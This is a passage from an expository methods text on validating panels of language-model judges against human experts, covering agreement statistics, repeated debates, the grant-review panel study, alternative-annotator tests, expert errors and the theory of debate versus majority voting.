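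Since each measure leaves something out, a study should report at least one measure of order and one of error size. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) does this for answers to questions about code, comparing the average score of three models with the average of three experts. Pearson correlation was 0.97, Spearman correlation was 0.94 and the mean absolute error was 5.2 points on a scale of 100. Overall, the models can therefore have scored at most 5.2 points above or below the experts, which rules out the problem in the five-plan example.

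### Ranking systems and scoring single outputs

Researchers often use panels to compare the systems that produced the outputs. Suppose two programs write two plans each. Experts give the first program's plans 4 and 5 and the second program's plans 1 and 2, while the panel gives them 5 and 4, then 2 and 1. The panel's average for each program matches the experts', at 4.5 and 1.5, but the panel ranks each program's two plans in the wrong order. The Pearson correlation across all four plans is still 0.8 because the difference between the programs is so large.

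The competing systems in *DeepRepoQA* were typically about 25 points apart, so part of its high correlation may have the same cause. Calculating the correlation separately for each system's answers would show how large that part is.

Averages also hide random errors. If a panel's errors on single outputs are independent and have a standard deviation of one point, its average over 100 outputs will typically be off by only a tenth of a point. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run unchanged. The overall score moved by about one point, but the verdict changed on 21.2% of prompts. These changes matter to anyone relying on a single verdict, even though someone choosing between the two models could ignore them.

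Farinas and colleagues also found closer agreement on averages than on single answers. GPT-5.4 and the human raters gave the chatbot average scores of 1.67 and 1.63 out of 2 for keeping to the university's policy documents, but their weighted kappa on single answers was only 0.40. For correctness, the kappa was 0.14 with one version of the chatbot and 0.46 with another. When GPT-5.4 and two other models each ranked a set of chatbots, their rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 with one another. These correlations are not directly comparable with the kappas, because the models' rankings were never compared with human rankings.

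Even a ranking can be more precise than the scores behind it justify. In *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for German public administration, GPT-4o Mini graded 200 answers per task ten times. The resulting confidence intervals were narrow enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but about as wide as the gaps between adjacent systems in the ranking. The researchers therefore recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers.

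### How certain a coefficient is

Many of these coefficients come from a few dozen outputs. The number of comparisons can also make a study look larger than it is. The 30 comparisons that Chu and colleagues report for each quality came from ten cases, each scored by three of five clinicians. A case that is unusually hard to judge therefore affects three comparisons. Chu and colleagues say they did not model this repetition, and they give no confidence intervals that account for it.

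The agreement rate is less certain if comparisons of the same output are positively correlated. Agreement on factuality in 23 of 30 comparisons is 77%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 88% if the comparisons are independent. When each output has m comparisons and comparisons of the same output have a correlation of ρ, n comparisons carry about as much information as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. With three comparisons per output and a correlation of 0.5, which is only a guess, 30 comparisons are equivalent to about 15 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 51% to 91%.

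A simple way to account for repeated scores of the same case is to resample whole cases. The researcher draws cases at random with replacement, keeps all the scores for each one, recalculates the coefficient, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) resampled questions 2,000 times in this way to study debates among copies of small models. Resampling clinicians as well would allow for differences between them, but five clinicians are too few to represent the profession, however many cases they score.

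The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three sets of responses from each system and had a panel of models grade each set three times. It warns against treating each system's nine results as independent, because gradings of the same response resemble one another. The responses varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as the gradings, so collecting new responses reduces uncertainty more than regrading the old ones.

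The intervals can change a conclusion. Bedi and colleagues report that their panel's agreement with clinicians, 0.47, was higher than the clinicians' average agreement with one another, 0.43. But the interval around the first figure, 0.10 to 0.69, is far too wide to show which is higher. A more precise test would calculate both figures on every resampled set of answers and take the difference. *MARO* (2026) cites a similar recommendation for comparing models: take the difference on each question before averaging, and account for related questions.

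### Agreement after a debate

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which raters working separately reach similar scores. In *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026), five models from five companies rated the complexity of 44 scenarios with an intraclass correlation of 0.997. Because the models did not confer, the figure is good evidence that another model would give similar ratings. As the paper points out, this agreement does not show that the ratings are correct by a human standard.

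After a debate, even the first of those conclusions no longer follows. If one agent gives a plan a 4 because it has just read another agent's case for a 4, its score is partly a copy of the other agent's. Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation can still be calculated, but they now measure how far the agents converged.

Much of that convergence comes from agents seeing each other's answers. Batra and colleagues compared debates with a control in which the same agents reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. Among groups that started out divided, 94% to 99% were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% in the control. Debate also increased the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points after three rounds. Most of the questions had fixed options, and the models had only 8 to 10 billion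 parameters.

Groups of models may also converge more readily than groups of people. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and built a matching group of agents for each, with every agent starting from one participant's original answer. The model groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their consensus did not indicate whether they were right. The gap remained after Shao accounted for the fact that many of the people never posted a message, while the agents almost always did.

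It makes sense to report convergence and correctness separately. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this for questions with known answers. Its consensus rate is the share of initially divided groups that end up unanimous, and its consensus correctness rate is the share of those new agreements that are right. For graded work, the correctness rate could be the share of new agreements that fall within one point of the expert reference. Claims about inter-rater reliability should rest on the scores the agents gave before they read one another's.

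### Four panels of grant reviewers

Human reviewers show the same problem. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) measured it directly in a study of grant panels, *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*. They divided 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) into four panels of 8 to 12. The panels drew on the same pool of 25 real cancer research applications and followed the NIH's usual procedure. Three reviewers on each panel read an application closely and scored it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications. After each discussion, the three reviewers announced their final scores and the remaining members added theirs.

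| Krippendorff's alpha | Within panels | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' scores before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Reviewers' scores after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Scores of the whole panel after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

By a common standard, scores with an alpha above 0.80 are reliable and those between 0.67 and 0.80 support tentative conclusions. Agreement within panels rose during discussion from almost nothing to just below 0.67. But after the discussion, agreement between panels was no better than chance.

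Pier and colleagues conclude that discussion made the panels agree less with each other. The table is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because its first row covers all the applications and the other two cover only those that reached discussion. Dropping the weaker half removes much of the real variation in quality, which lowers alpha even if reviewers behave the same way. For the discussed applications alone, agreement between panels was already −0.012 before discussion. Among the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores widened from 0.71 to 1.31 points, which suggests some divergence but could be chance with so few applications (p = 0.051). The safer conclusion is that discussion greatly increased agreement within panels and did little or nothing to increase it between them.

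In one example from the recordings, two panels began with the same average score of 3.0 for an application. In the first panel, all three reviewers announced a 4 after the discussion. The chair then remarked that their concerns were serious and that 4 was still a very good score, so one reviewer moved to 5 and the other two followed. The second panel finished at 3.0. Each panel had developed its own idea of what a given score meant. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, compare this to judging temperature, since 41 degrees Fahrenheit counts as warm in Wisconsin and cold in Florida.

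Such large swings may be unusual. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. Reviewers also do not always start out so far apart. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which covers a large European research programme, reports that experts' first scores agreed closely with each other and with the score they later settled on together. But comparing experts' scores with the outcome of their own meeting cannot show whether a different group would have reached the same score. Researchers in an earlier Finnish study, which Pier and colleagues cite, randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels and gave both the same 65 applications. They found that discussion did not make the scores more reliable.

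### Running the debate again

The equivalent test for language models is to hold several separate debates about the same outputs and compare the consensus scores. Suppose a panel debates five plans and settles unanimously on 4, 3, 5, 2 and 4. The designers then clear the agents' memory and repeat the debates, and the panel settles unanimously on 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4. Alpha among the agents is 1 in each set of debates, but alpha between the two sets of consensus scores is only 0.05.

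The reason is clear once the variance is divided up. Let P be the variance that comes from differences between plans to which every debate responds in the same way. Let D be the variance that comes from what a particular debate happens to settle on, perhaps because of which agent spoke first. Let A be the variance that remains between the agents when a debate ends. The agreement between agents in the same debate is

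(P + D) / (P + D + A).

As the agents converge, A falls towards zero and the ratio rises to 1, however large D is. All the agents in a debate share its accidents, so the formula counts those accidents as if they were facts about the plan. If each debate ends in unanimity, the agreement between separate debates is

P / (P + D),

which is the reliability of the consensus score.

Suppose P is 0.6 and D is 0.4. The agents in each debate agree perfectly, but the reliability of their consensus score is only 0.60. Suppose also that the agents' errors before the debate were independent, with a variance of 0.9. The reliability of a single first score would be 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9), or 0.40, and the reliability of the average of three first scores would be 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 0.67. Debate here raises the visible agreement from 0.40 to 1 but gives a slightly less repeatable result than averaging the first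 scores. If D were small enough, debate would give the more repeatable result. Designers can only find out which method is more repeatable for their own panel by repeating its debates.

*Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) comes close to this test. It took 651 cases in which agents had agreed in the first round about whether a document was relevant to a search, and had the agents continue to a fifth round. They still agreed in 625 cases, or 96%. But the later rounds started from the existing agreement, so they show only that agents keep to a consensus once they reach it. A new debate might have reached a different one. About 5% of the agreements were spurious, and extra rounds did not reduce that share.

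*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports three separate debate runs for each condition. On one set of hard arithmetic problems, debates among copies of a Ministral model were right 18%, 21% and 23% of the time. Those averages are fairly stable, but they don't show whether the panel solved the same problems each time. Two runs could both score 21% without sharing a single correct answer, so measuring their agreement requires comparing their answers to each problem.

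Repeated runs can vary widely when a procedure has a threshold. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines a scoring system that holds a second round only if the first scores differ enough. Over five runs per statement, small differences in the first scores determined whether some statements got a second round. A measure of how the agents revised their scores was the same in every run for one statement, while for another its standard deviation was more than twice its mean.

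Each debate must start without the earlier transcripts or stored replies like those that made Anand's judges look perfectly consistent at first. Repeating a debate with the same models and prompts measures how much the score depends on chance, while changing the speaking order or replacing a model measures how much it depends on the design. The outputs should cover the full range of quality, since using only good proposals would lower the coefficient, as happened in the grant study. Krippendorff's alpha suits the comparison because it does not assume any link between the first debate about one plan and the first debate about another. Debates that end without a decision should be counted separately, because dropping them would leave only the easier outputs.

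A consensus score that every debate repeats can still be wrong, so the panel's scores also have to be compared with those of experts.

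## What counts as matching the experts

Suppose a hospital has six clinicians who score study plans for soundness from 1 to 5, and it wants to know whether a panel of models could take over some of the work. The usual argument for the panel runs as follows:

1. The clinicians' scores agree with one another at some level, x.
2. The panel's scores agree with the clinicians' average at x or higher.
3. The panel can therefore replace a clinician.

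*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a software engineering study that compared GPT-4 with six people who rated commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to code changes. GPT-4's scores correlated with the average human score about as well as pairs of people correlated with each other, and the study's researchers took this as evidence of comparable performance. But a panel of models can show these correlations and still score much less accurately than any of the people.

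### One person against an average

The two premises measure different kinds of agreement. When two clinicians are compared, the errors of both affect how closely they agree. When the hospital averages six clinicians' scores, much of their error cancels out, so the average is easier to match than a single clinician's score.

Suppose each clinician's score is the plan's true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error both have a variance of 1. If a scorer has an error variance of m, its correlation with the average of k clinicians is

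r = 1 / √[(1 + m)(1 + 1/k)].

Two clinicians' scores correlate at 0.50, so x is 0.50. A panel as accurate as one clinician would correlate at 0.65 with the average of all six clinicians' scores, so it would seem more accurate than a single clinician. A panel with 2.4 times a clinician's error variance would still correlate with that average at 0.50 and satisfy the second premise.

A fairer comparison also measures clinicians against a pooled score, which is easier to agree with than one person's score. The hospital holds out one clinician, pools the scores of the other five, and measures how well the held-out clinician agrees with the pooled score. Repeating this for each clinician gives the matched human baseline. In the example it is also 0.65, which correctly shows that the panel is only as accurate as a single clinician.

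The hospital also has to choose how to pool the clinicians' scores. If the six clinicians give a plan 2, 2, 2, 4, 5 and 5, the most common score is 2, the mean is 3.33 and the median is 3, a score none of them gave. A model panel that gives the plan a 2 matches the experts exactly if the hospital uses the most common score as the expert reference, but is 1 point below the median and 1.33 below the mean. The clinicians could instead discuss the plan and agree on a score, but as with the grant panels, another group might agree on a different one.

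### Three software benchmarks

He and colleagues reanalysed three published sets of ratings. They used the best-performing model from each original study, and none of these models took part in a debate.

- For 1,163 short summaries of code, three people rated how adequate, concise and fluent each summary was. The model was GPT-4 Turbo.
- For 400 commit messages, six people rated how well each message described what had changed and why. The model was GPT-4.
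- For 124 pieces of Java code, nine people rated readability. The model was Mistral Large.

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for some of the comparisons. The pooled score is the median.

| Ratings | Humans with one another | Model with pooled score | Held-out human with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary adequacy, Java | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Summary adequacy, Python | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
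| Commit messages, "what" | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages, "why" | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Against the matched baseline, the models scored below the held-out human in all nine of the study's comparisons, although the shortfall for "why" was only 0.03 and the one for readability could be chance. By the usual argument, however, the models could replace a person for both, because in each case the second column is higher than the first.

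The baseline works less well with small groups. When only three people rate a summary, the held-out person's score is compared with the median of the other two, which removes little noise. The values in the first and third columns are therefore close for the summaries, and matching cannot correct much.

### Disputed items

An overall figure also doesn't show how much the human raters disagree on each item. He et al. therefore sorted the items by how much the raters agreed. They counted a commit message as disputed if its highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart, which was true of 50% of the messages for "why" and 45% for "what". All six raters gave the same score to only 21% of the messages for "why" and 8.5% for "what".

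On the disputed messages, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled score on "why" was 0.63, while a held-out human's agreement with the others' median was 0.57. That lead of 0.06 is small enough to be chance. The lead looks much larger, at 0.24 before rounding, when GPT-4's figure is compared with the humans' agreement with one another, which was 0.40.

Selecting only disputed items creates another problem, which a matched baseline does not remove. Suppose three equally good raters score a thousand summaries, and a researcher keeps only those on which all three scores differ. Some of these summaries are hard to judge, and others are included because a rater made a mistake. The selection guarantees that none of the three raters ever matches another on the remaining summaries. A fourth rater of the same ability would match one of the three fairly often, and so would look better than all of them.

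He and colleagues used this rule for the code summaries. On the disputed ones, human agreement about adequacy was close to zero, and GPT-4 Turbo led the matched baseline by 0.43 in both Java and Python. To test whether selection could explain this lead, they held out one of the three raters, used disagreement between the other two to identify disputed summaries, and compared the held-out rater with those two. The held-out rater led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. On the same summaries, against the same two raters, GPT-4 Turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30. The model's original lead is therefore not evidence that it judges difficult summaries better than people do.

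A cleaner check uses three of the six raters to decide which messages are disputed and the other three to provide the human baseline and the pooled score. Averaged over all 20 ways of choosing the first group, GPT-4's lead on "why" was only 0.03. GPT-4 still had a small advantage when He and colleagues skipped the pooling and compared it with each rater separately. Its agreement with the raters was 0.07 higher than their agreement with each other. This comparison did not use separate groups to select and score the messages, so selection may account for some of the difference.

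Selecting items on which everyone agrees has the opposite effect, because human agreement is then perfect by definition and any model must fall short. When He and colleagues sorted the messages without using the held-out person's score, human agreement on the consensus messages fell from 1 to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 was still significantly below both figures. For readability, the equivalent correction cut Mistral Large's shortfall by about half, from 0.27 to 0.13, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

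### A negotiating panel and a silent one

He and colleagues also tested two multi-agent methods for scoring code. In CodeVisionary, each agent writes a report with a score, and the agents then negotiate towards a consensus score. SE-Jury applies several judging strategies to the same model and combines their scores without negotiation, so only CodeVisionary involves a debate. Both ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model than the three newer single models in the comparison (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5), because so many calls to a larger model would have cost too much.

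| Ratings | Held-out human | CodeVisionary | SE-Jury | Three larger single models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary adequacy, Java | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.49 to 0.59 |
| Summary conciseness, Java | 0.56 | 0.53 | −0.19 | −0.01 to 0.24 |
| Summary fluency, Java | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| Commit messages, "what" | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.54 |
| Commit messages, "why" | 0.78 | 0.37 | −0.04 | 0.60 to 0.64 |
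| Readability | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.17 to 0.19 |

Results vary widely by task. CodeVisionary matched people on conciseness but barely agreed with them on fluency. SE-Jury's scores for "why" matched the human scores no better than chance. On readability, both methods matched the held-out human, while the larger models did much worse.

To see what the multi-agent design contributed, it is better to compare each method with GPT-5.4 mini working alone. He and colleagues do this with a measure of their own, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), on which random scoring gets 0 and the humans get 1. For each item i, let Cᵢ be the average distance between two human scores, Dᵢ the average distance between the model's score and a human score, and Rᵢ the same distance for a scorer that draws scores at random in the proportions the humans used. The weight wᵢ is Rᵢ − Cᵢ, or zero if that is negative, and

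HCA = Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Dᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Cᵢ).

The weights reduce the influence of disputed items without a fixed cut-off. If all five scores are equally common overall, an item that three people score 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2. An item scored 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one scored 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of zero.

By this measure, CodeVisionary scored higher than GPT-5.4 mini alone on six of the nine comparisons and lower on three. Its clearest gains were on conciseness, where it scored 0.05 compared with −0.32 in Java, and 0.49 compared with 0.12 in Python. On "why" it scored 0.53 compared with 0.62, a difference that could be chance. SE-Jury scored higher than GPT-5.4 mini alone on four comparisons and lower on five, including "why", where it scored only 0.05.

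The negotiating method therefore did better overall than the silent one, but negotiation is not the only difference between them. The study does not report the scores CodeVisionary's agents gave before negotiating, so the gain on conciseness could have come from the separate reports.

The success on readability is also weaker than it looks. GPT-5.4 mini alone had an HCA of 0.99, and the intervals around all three scores overlap. The nine raters were an easy standard to match because they barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was only 0.23, so a typical rater was not much closer to the others than a random scorer would be. Even Gemma 7B, a small model that anyone can download, reached an HCA of 0.79.

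### A test for replacing a person

A matched baseline shows how a model compares with a person, but not how close is close enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. The procedure needs at least three people and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

The procedure holds out each person in turn. For every item, it checks whether the model or the held-out person is closer to the remaining people, and a tie counts for both. Let ρₘ be the share of items on which the model is at least as close, and ρₕ the share on which the person is. The model beats that person if a statistical test supports

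ρₘ > ρₕ − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, who are members of the public paid by the task. After a correction for making several comparisons, the model passes if it beats at least half the people.

The size of the allowance can determine whether a panel passes. Suppose a panel and three clinicians score 100 plans. When the panel is compared with each clinician in turn, the panel's score is closer to the other two clinicians' scores on 25 plans, the clinician's is closer on 30, and they tie on 45. The panel loses more often than it wins against every clinician, but it passes with an allowance of 0.2 and fails with 0.1. A pass therefore means that the hospital has said it would accept this loss of accuracy, and a hospital that would not accept it needs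 a smaller allowance.

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models from 2024 on ten sets of ratings. On nine sets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. But with a plain prompt, none of the six passed on MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues had used to argue that a model could replace human judges. The result also depended on the quality being rated. For photographs of skin lesions, models passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, so a pass on one part of a rubric doesn't justify trusting the panel with the rest. Combining the votes of several models and prompts, without discussion, generally did no better than giving a single model a few worked examples.

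Calderon and colleagues point out weaknesses in their own test. In one dataset, experts gave 89% of news summaries the top score of 5 for consistency, so a model that always answered 5 would pass. They suggest giving more weight to items with rarer scores. A researcher could also make a model look good by comparing it with careless annotators, so they ask researchers to report how much the annotators agreed with each other alongside the result.

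They also prove that when the test measures closeness by squared distance, the best possible scorer always gives the mean of the human scores and never loses to anyone. Suppose three clinicians give a plan 4, 4 and 2, and only the one who gave the 2 noticed that the plan lacks a control. A panel that gives 3.33 will be closer to the other two clinicians than the one who found the flaw is. The test measures how well a scorer represents the group, which is the right thing to measure only if the group is usually right.

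In many projects, different people rate different items, so there is no fixed group to hold someone out from. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) instead repeatedly draws at least three human scores for each item, replaces one with the model's score and measures how much agreement changes. By default, with three scores per item, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. For example, if human agreement is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60 and may rise to 0.66, so agreement may fall to 0.34. Across 18 models and 20 sets of ratings, the models passed in 71 of the 201 combinations tested, and in 95 when each used its best prompt.

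Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, which the readability ratings barely reach. The test also replaces just one of several scores. Passing it does not justify replacing all the clinicians with the same panel, because nobody would then be left to outvote a mistake the panel always makes.

### Who counts as an expert

The argument at the start of this section depends on the human raters being experts. In He and colleagues' study, six volunteers rated the commit messages and nine computer science students rated the Java code. These are reasonable raters, but a senior engineer who has to maintain the code might rate it differently.

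SummEval, a widely used set of 1,600 summaries of news articles, shows how much the choice of raters can matter. Three experts with a background in summarisation research and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The crowd workers barely distinguished between these four qualities, but the experts did. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared the models Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with the experts' median rating on 320 of the summaries.

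On fluency, the crowd's agreement with the experts was −0.39 across the full set, compared with −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. All three did worse than chance. On the other three qualities, the models' agreement with the experts was between 0.48 and 0.64. A panel validated against crowd workers could match the crowd on fluency and still disagree with the experts.

The models' failure on fluency may come partly from the rubric, which asked for text without formatting problems, although every summary in the set is in lower case. The experts evidently overlooked this, as did the annotators in Kim and colleagues' study who gave full marks to a lower-case summary. Haldar and colleagues found information about fluency, as the experts understood it, in the models' internal activations. A simple classifier trained to predict the expert scores from these activations had an agreement with the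 experts of 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen. Some of that agreement may come from the classifier recognising the source article or the system that wrote the summary, since the same articles and systems could appear in both the training and test data. But the result suggests that the models applied a different standard from the experts, which is easier to correct than an inability to tell good sentences from bad ones.

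When only one trusted expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest comparing the model with non-experts to see which comes closer to the expert's scores. A hospital that cannot afford a second specialist could use this comparison to choose between a panel of models and a trainee. The comparison doesn't show whether either substitute is good enough.

Expertise can also be very narrow. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gathered 50 unpublished research problems from specialists across theoretical physics. They doubt that any one physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the problems. A professor of fluid dynamics who graded a problem about black holes would be closer to an educated outsider than to an expert.

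### When the experts are wrong

Chandra and colleagues found cases where a model disagreed with the experts and was right, which every comparison so far would count as the model's mistake. They tested AI agents on the 50 problems, whose answers a program can check, and at first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the physicists corrected these, all of those answers were right, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. The one problem it missed asked for an equation to fit a curve, and no other agent solved it either.

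A larger audit found the same problem in published tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review questions in their own fields from six physics benchmarks. The review separated real mistakes by the model from faulty questions or answer keys and from errors in the automatic grading. One grader gave no marks for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the same value written as √6P/18.

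On the three benchmarks that drew on existing exercises and exams, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 apparent failures (97%) to the benchmark or the grader and four to the model. They reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. Incorrect keys are much more common among those questions than among questions in general, so the 97% figure does not apply to the benchmarks as a whole.

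Reviewing only the questions the model got wrong also favours the model. If the key and the model make the same mistake, nobody reviews the question and the answer still counts as correct. Removing faulty questions can also raise a score without any new correct answers. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% while the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. That is about 96 correct answers before the audit and 91 after it, so the rise came from removing questions. CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter physics, gives better evidence because the physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions, repairing 29 of them, and the score rose from 61% to 87%.

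Single agents or models solved all these problems without a debate. The physicists could settle what counted as an error because the problems have definite answers. But a clinician who gave a plan a 2 for soundness may read the panel's argument for a 4 and reasonably keep the 2.

### Error, disagreement and noise

If the six clinicians' median score for a plan is 2 and the panel gives it a 4, the hospital's conclusion should depend on why the scores differ.

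The clinicians may have made an error, such as all writing that the plan had no control wards when the panel found them described in an appendix. Anyone can check the appendix. If the wards are there, the reference should change and the panel should get credit for its 4. The hospital should check before it changes anything, since a panel can argue just as fluently for an appendix that does not exist. It should also check some of the plans on which the panel and the clinicians agree, or it will find only errors that count in the panel's favour.

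Experts may instead disagree for good reasons. Four clinicians may think that a study without a control is not worth running, while two accept it as a cheap pilot. All six know the same facts and would give the same scores next month. Asking more clinicians would show how common each view is but would not resolve the disagreement. A panel that gives a 4 agrees with the minority, which is a mistake only if the hospital has decided that a control is essential. In that case, the rubric should include that requirement. Chandra and colleagues faced a simple version of this problem when two of their questions left a convention open, and they accepted an answer under each convention that the agents had used.

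If the hospital has not decided, it needs to know whether the panel agrees with the same camp every time. The overall tests can miss this. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and suggest running the test separately for each group.

The remaining possibility is noise. A clinician may have been tired, skimmed the methods or hesitated between 2 and 3. The hospital can measure this by asking the same clinicians to score some plans again without seeing their earlier scores. If their scores often change by a point or more, a gap of that size between the panel and one clinician means very little. More clinicians do help here, because their errors average out.

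Noise also limits how closely even a perfect panel could match the experts. In the earlier example, where quality and error have equal variance, a panel that always gave a plan its true quality would correlate with one clinician at only 0.71, and with the average of six at 0.93. A designer who responded to the 0.71 by adjusting the panel to follow that clinician more closely would make its scores less accurate.

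## Debate compared with a simple vote

Three scoring agents check whether a plan to test a sepsis alert includes control wards. The plan mentions "comparison wards", so two agents answer yes. The third has read a footnote showing that these are the same wards a year earlier, so it correctly answers no. A majority vote gives the wrong answer. In a debate, the third agent can point to the footnote and the others can check it, but they may also talk the third agent out of its correct answer.

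In these studies, the alternative to debate is a simple vote, in which the agents answer separately and the most common answer wins. Debate is worth the extra computation only if it changes more votes from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Researchers can count both kinds of change most easily on questions with a known right answer.

### The case for debate

Hu and colleagues offer a proof that debate beats voting. They assume that each response reflects a "latent concept", which is an interpretation of the task. In the example, the right interpretation is that the comparison wards are the same wards a year earlier, and the wrong one is that they are separate wards. An agent that reads the other responses changes how likely it considers each interpretation. If θ is an interpretation, x is the task and z₁ to zₙ are the responses, its new belief is

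P(θ | x, z₁, …, zₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(x | θ) · P(z₁ | θ) · … · P(zₙ | θ).

A response shifts an agent's belief more when it is much more likely under one interpretation than the other. Suppose an agent starts with even odds, a bare "yes" is twice as likely under the wrong interpretation, and a quotation from the footnote is ten times as likely under the right one. After two bare "yes" answers and one quotation, the odds are 10 to 4 in favour of the right interpretation, a probability of 71%.

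The proof assumes that the right interpretation makes both the task and a right answer more likely than any wrong interpretation does. It also assumes that no agent completely rules out any interpretation, and that the discussion affects an agent's next answer only through the interpretation the agent adopts. Two other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The agents' responses must be independent once the interpretation is fixed, and at least one agent must start with reasoning that the right interpretation explains best.

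Answers from copies of the same model may not be independent. If six agents independently answer yes and a seventh quotes the footnote, the odds for the right interpretation are 10 to 64, a probability of 14%. But if all six made the same slip for the same reason, their answers provide only as much evidence as one, and the odds should be 10 to 2, or 83%. An agent that still counts the six separately will reach the wrong conclusion from evidence that favours the right one. Hu and colleagues accept that the assumption of independence may fail when agents copy one another or share strong biases. It is particularly hard to defend after the first round, because by then every agent has read the same messages.

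Under the other assumption, at least one agent starts out correct, but one may not be enough. The first of the two main theorems establishes only that a group with at least one well-founded response will do better in the next round than a group with none. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested this by controlling how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer. The agent, a copy of GPT-4o, was right 5.6% of the time with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. One correct peer helped, consistent with the theorem, but the agent was still usually wrong when the other three peers were wrong.

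According to the second, stronger theorem, the debate's final answer is more likely to be right than the first majority vote. This holds in practice only if good arguments gain support over the rounds and poor arguments do not overturn majorities that were already right.

### Why debate might change nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that, under their assumptions, debate does not change an agent's expected belief in the right answer. This makes the belief a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game, which can rise or fall but is expected to stay the same.

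In their model, an agent's belief works like a bag of tokens, each marked with an answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of the tokens. After each round, the agent adds one token for every answer it sees, including its own. If three agents each start with three tokens for the right answer and two for a wrong one, each has a 60% chance of being right. Their chances in the next round depend on how many of them answer correctly in the first.

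| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Chance of being right in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8, or 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8, or 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8, or 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8, or 75% |

The figures in the last column, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%. A single debate can help or harm the agents considerably, but the gains and losses cancel out.

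A vote, by contrast, improves accuracy immediately. At least two of the three agents are right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for one agent. If the agents vote again after a round of debate, the figure falls slightly, to 64.2%. Debate leaves the average agent's accuracy unchanged, but the agents have now all seen the same three answers, so they agree more often and are more likely to make the same mistake. The chance that all three are right rises from 21.6% to 23.6%, and the chance that all three are wrong rises from 6.4% to 7.8%.

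The theorem requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it sees. Identical agents that all see one another meet this condition. For agents that differ, Choi and colleagues prove a similar result about the group's collective belief.

### What separates the two results

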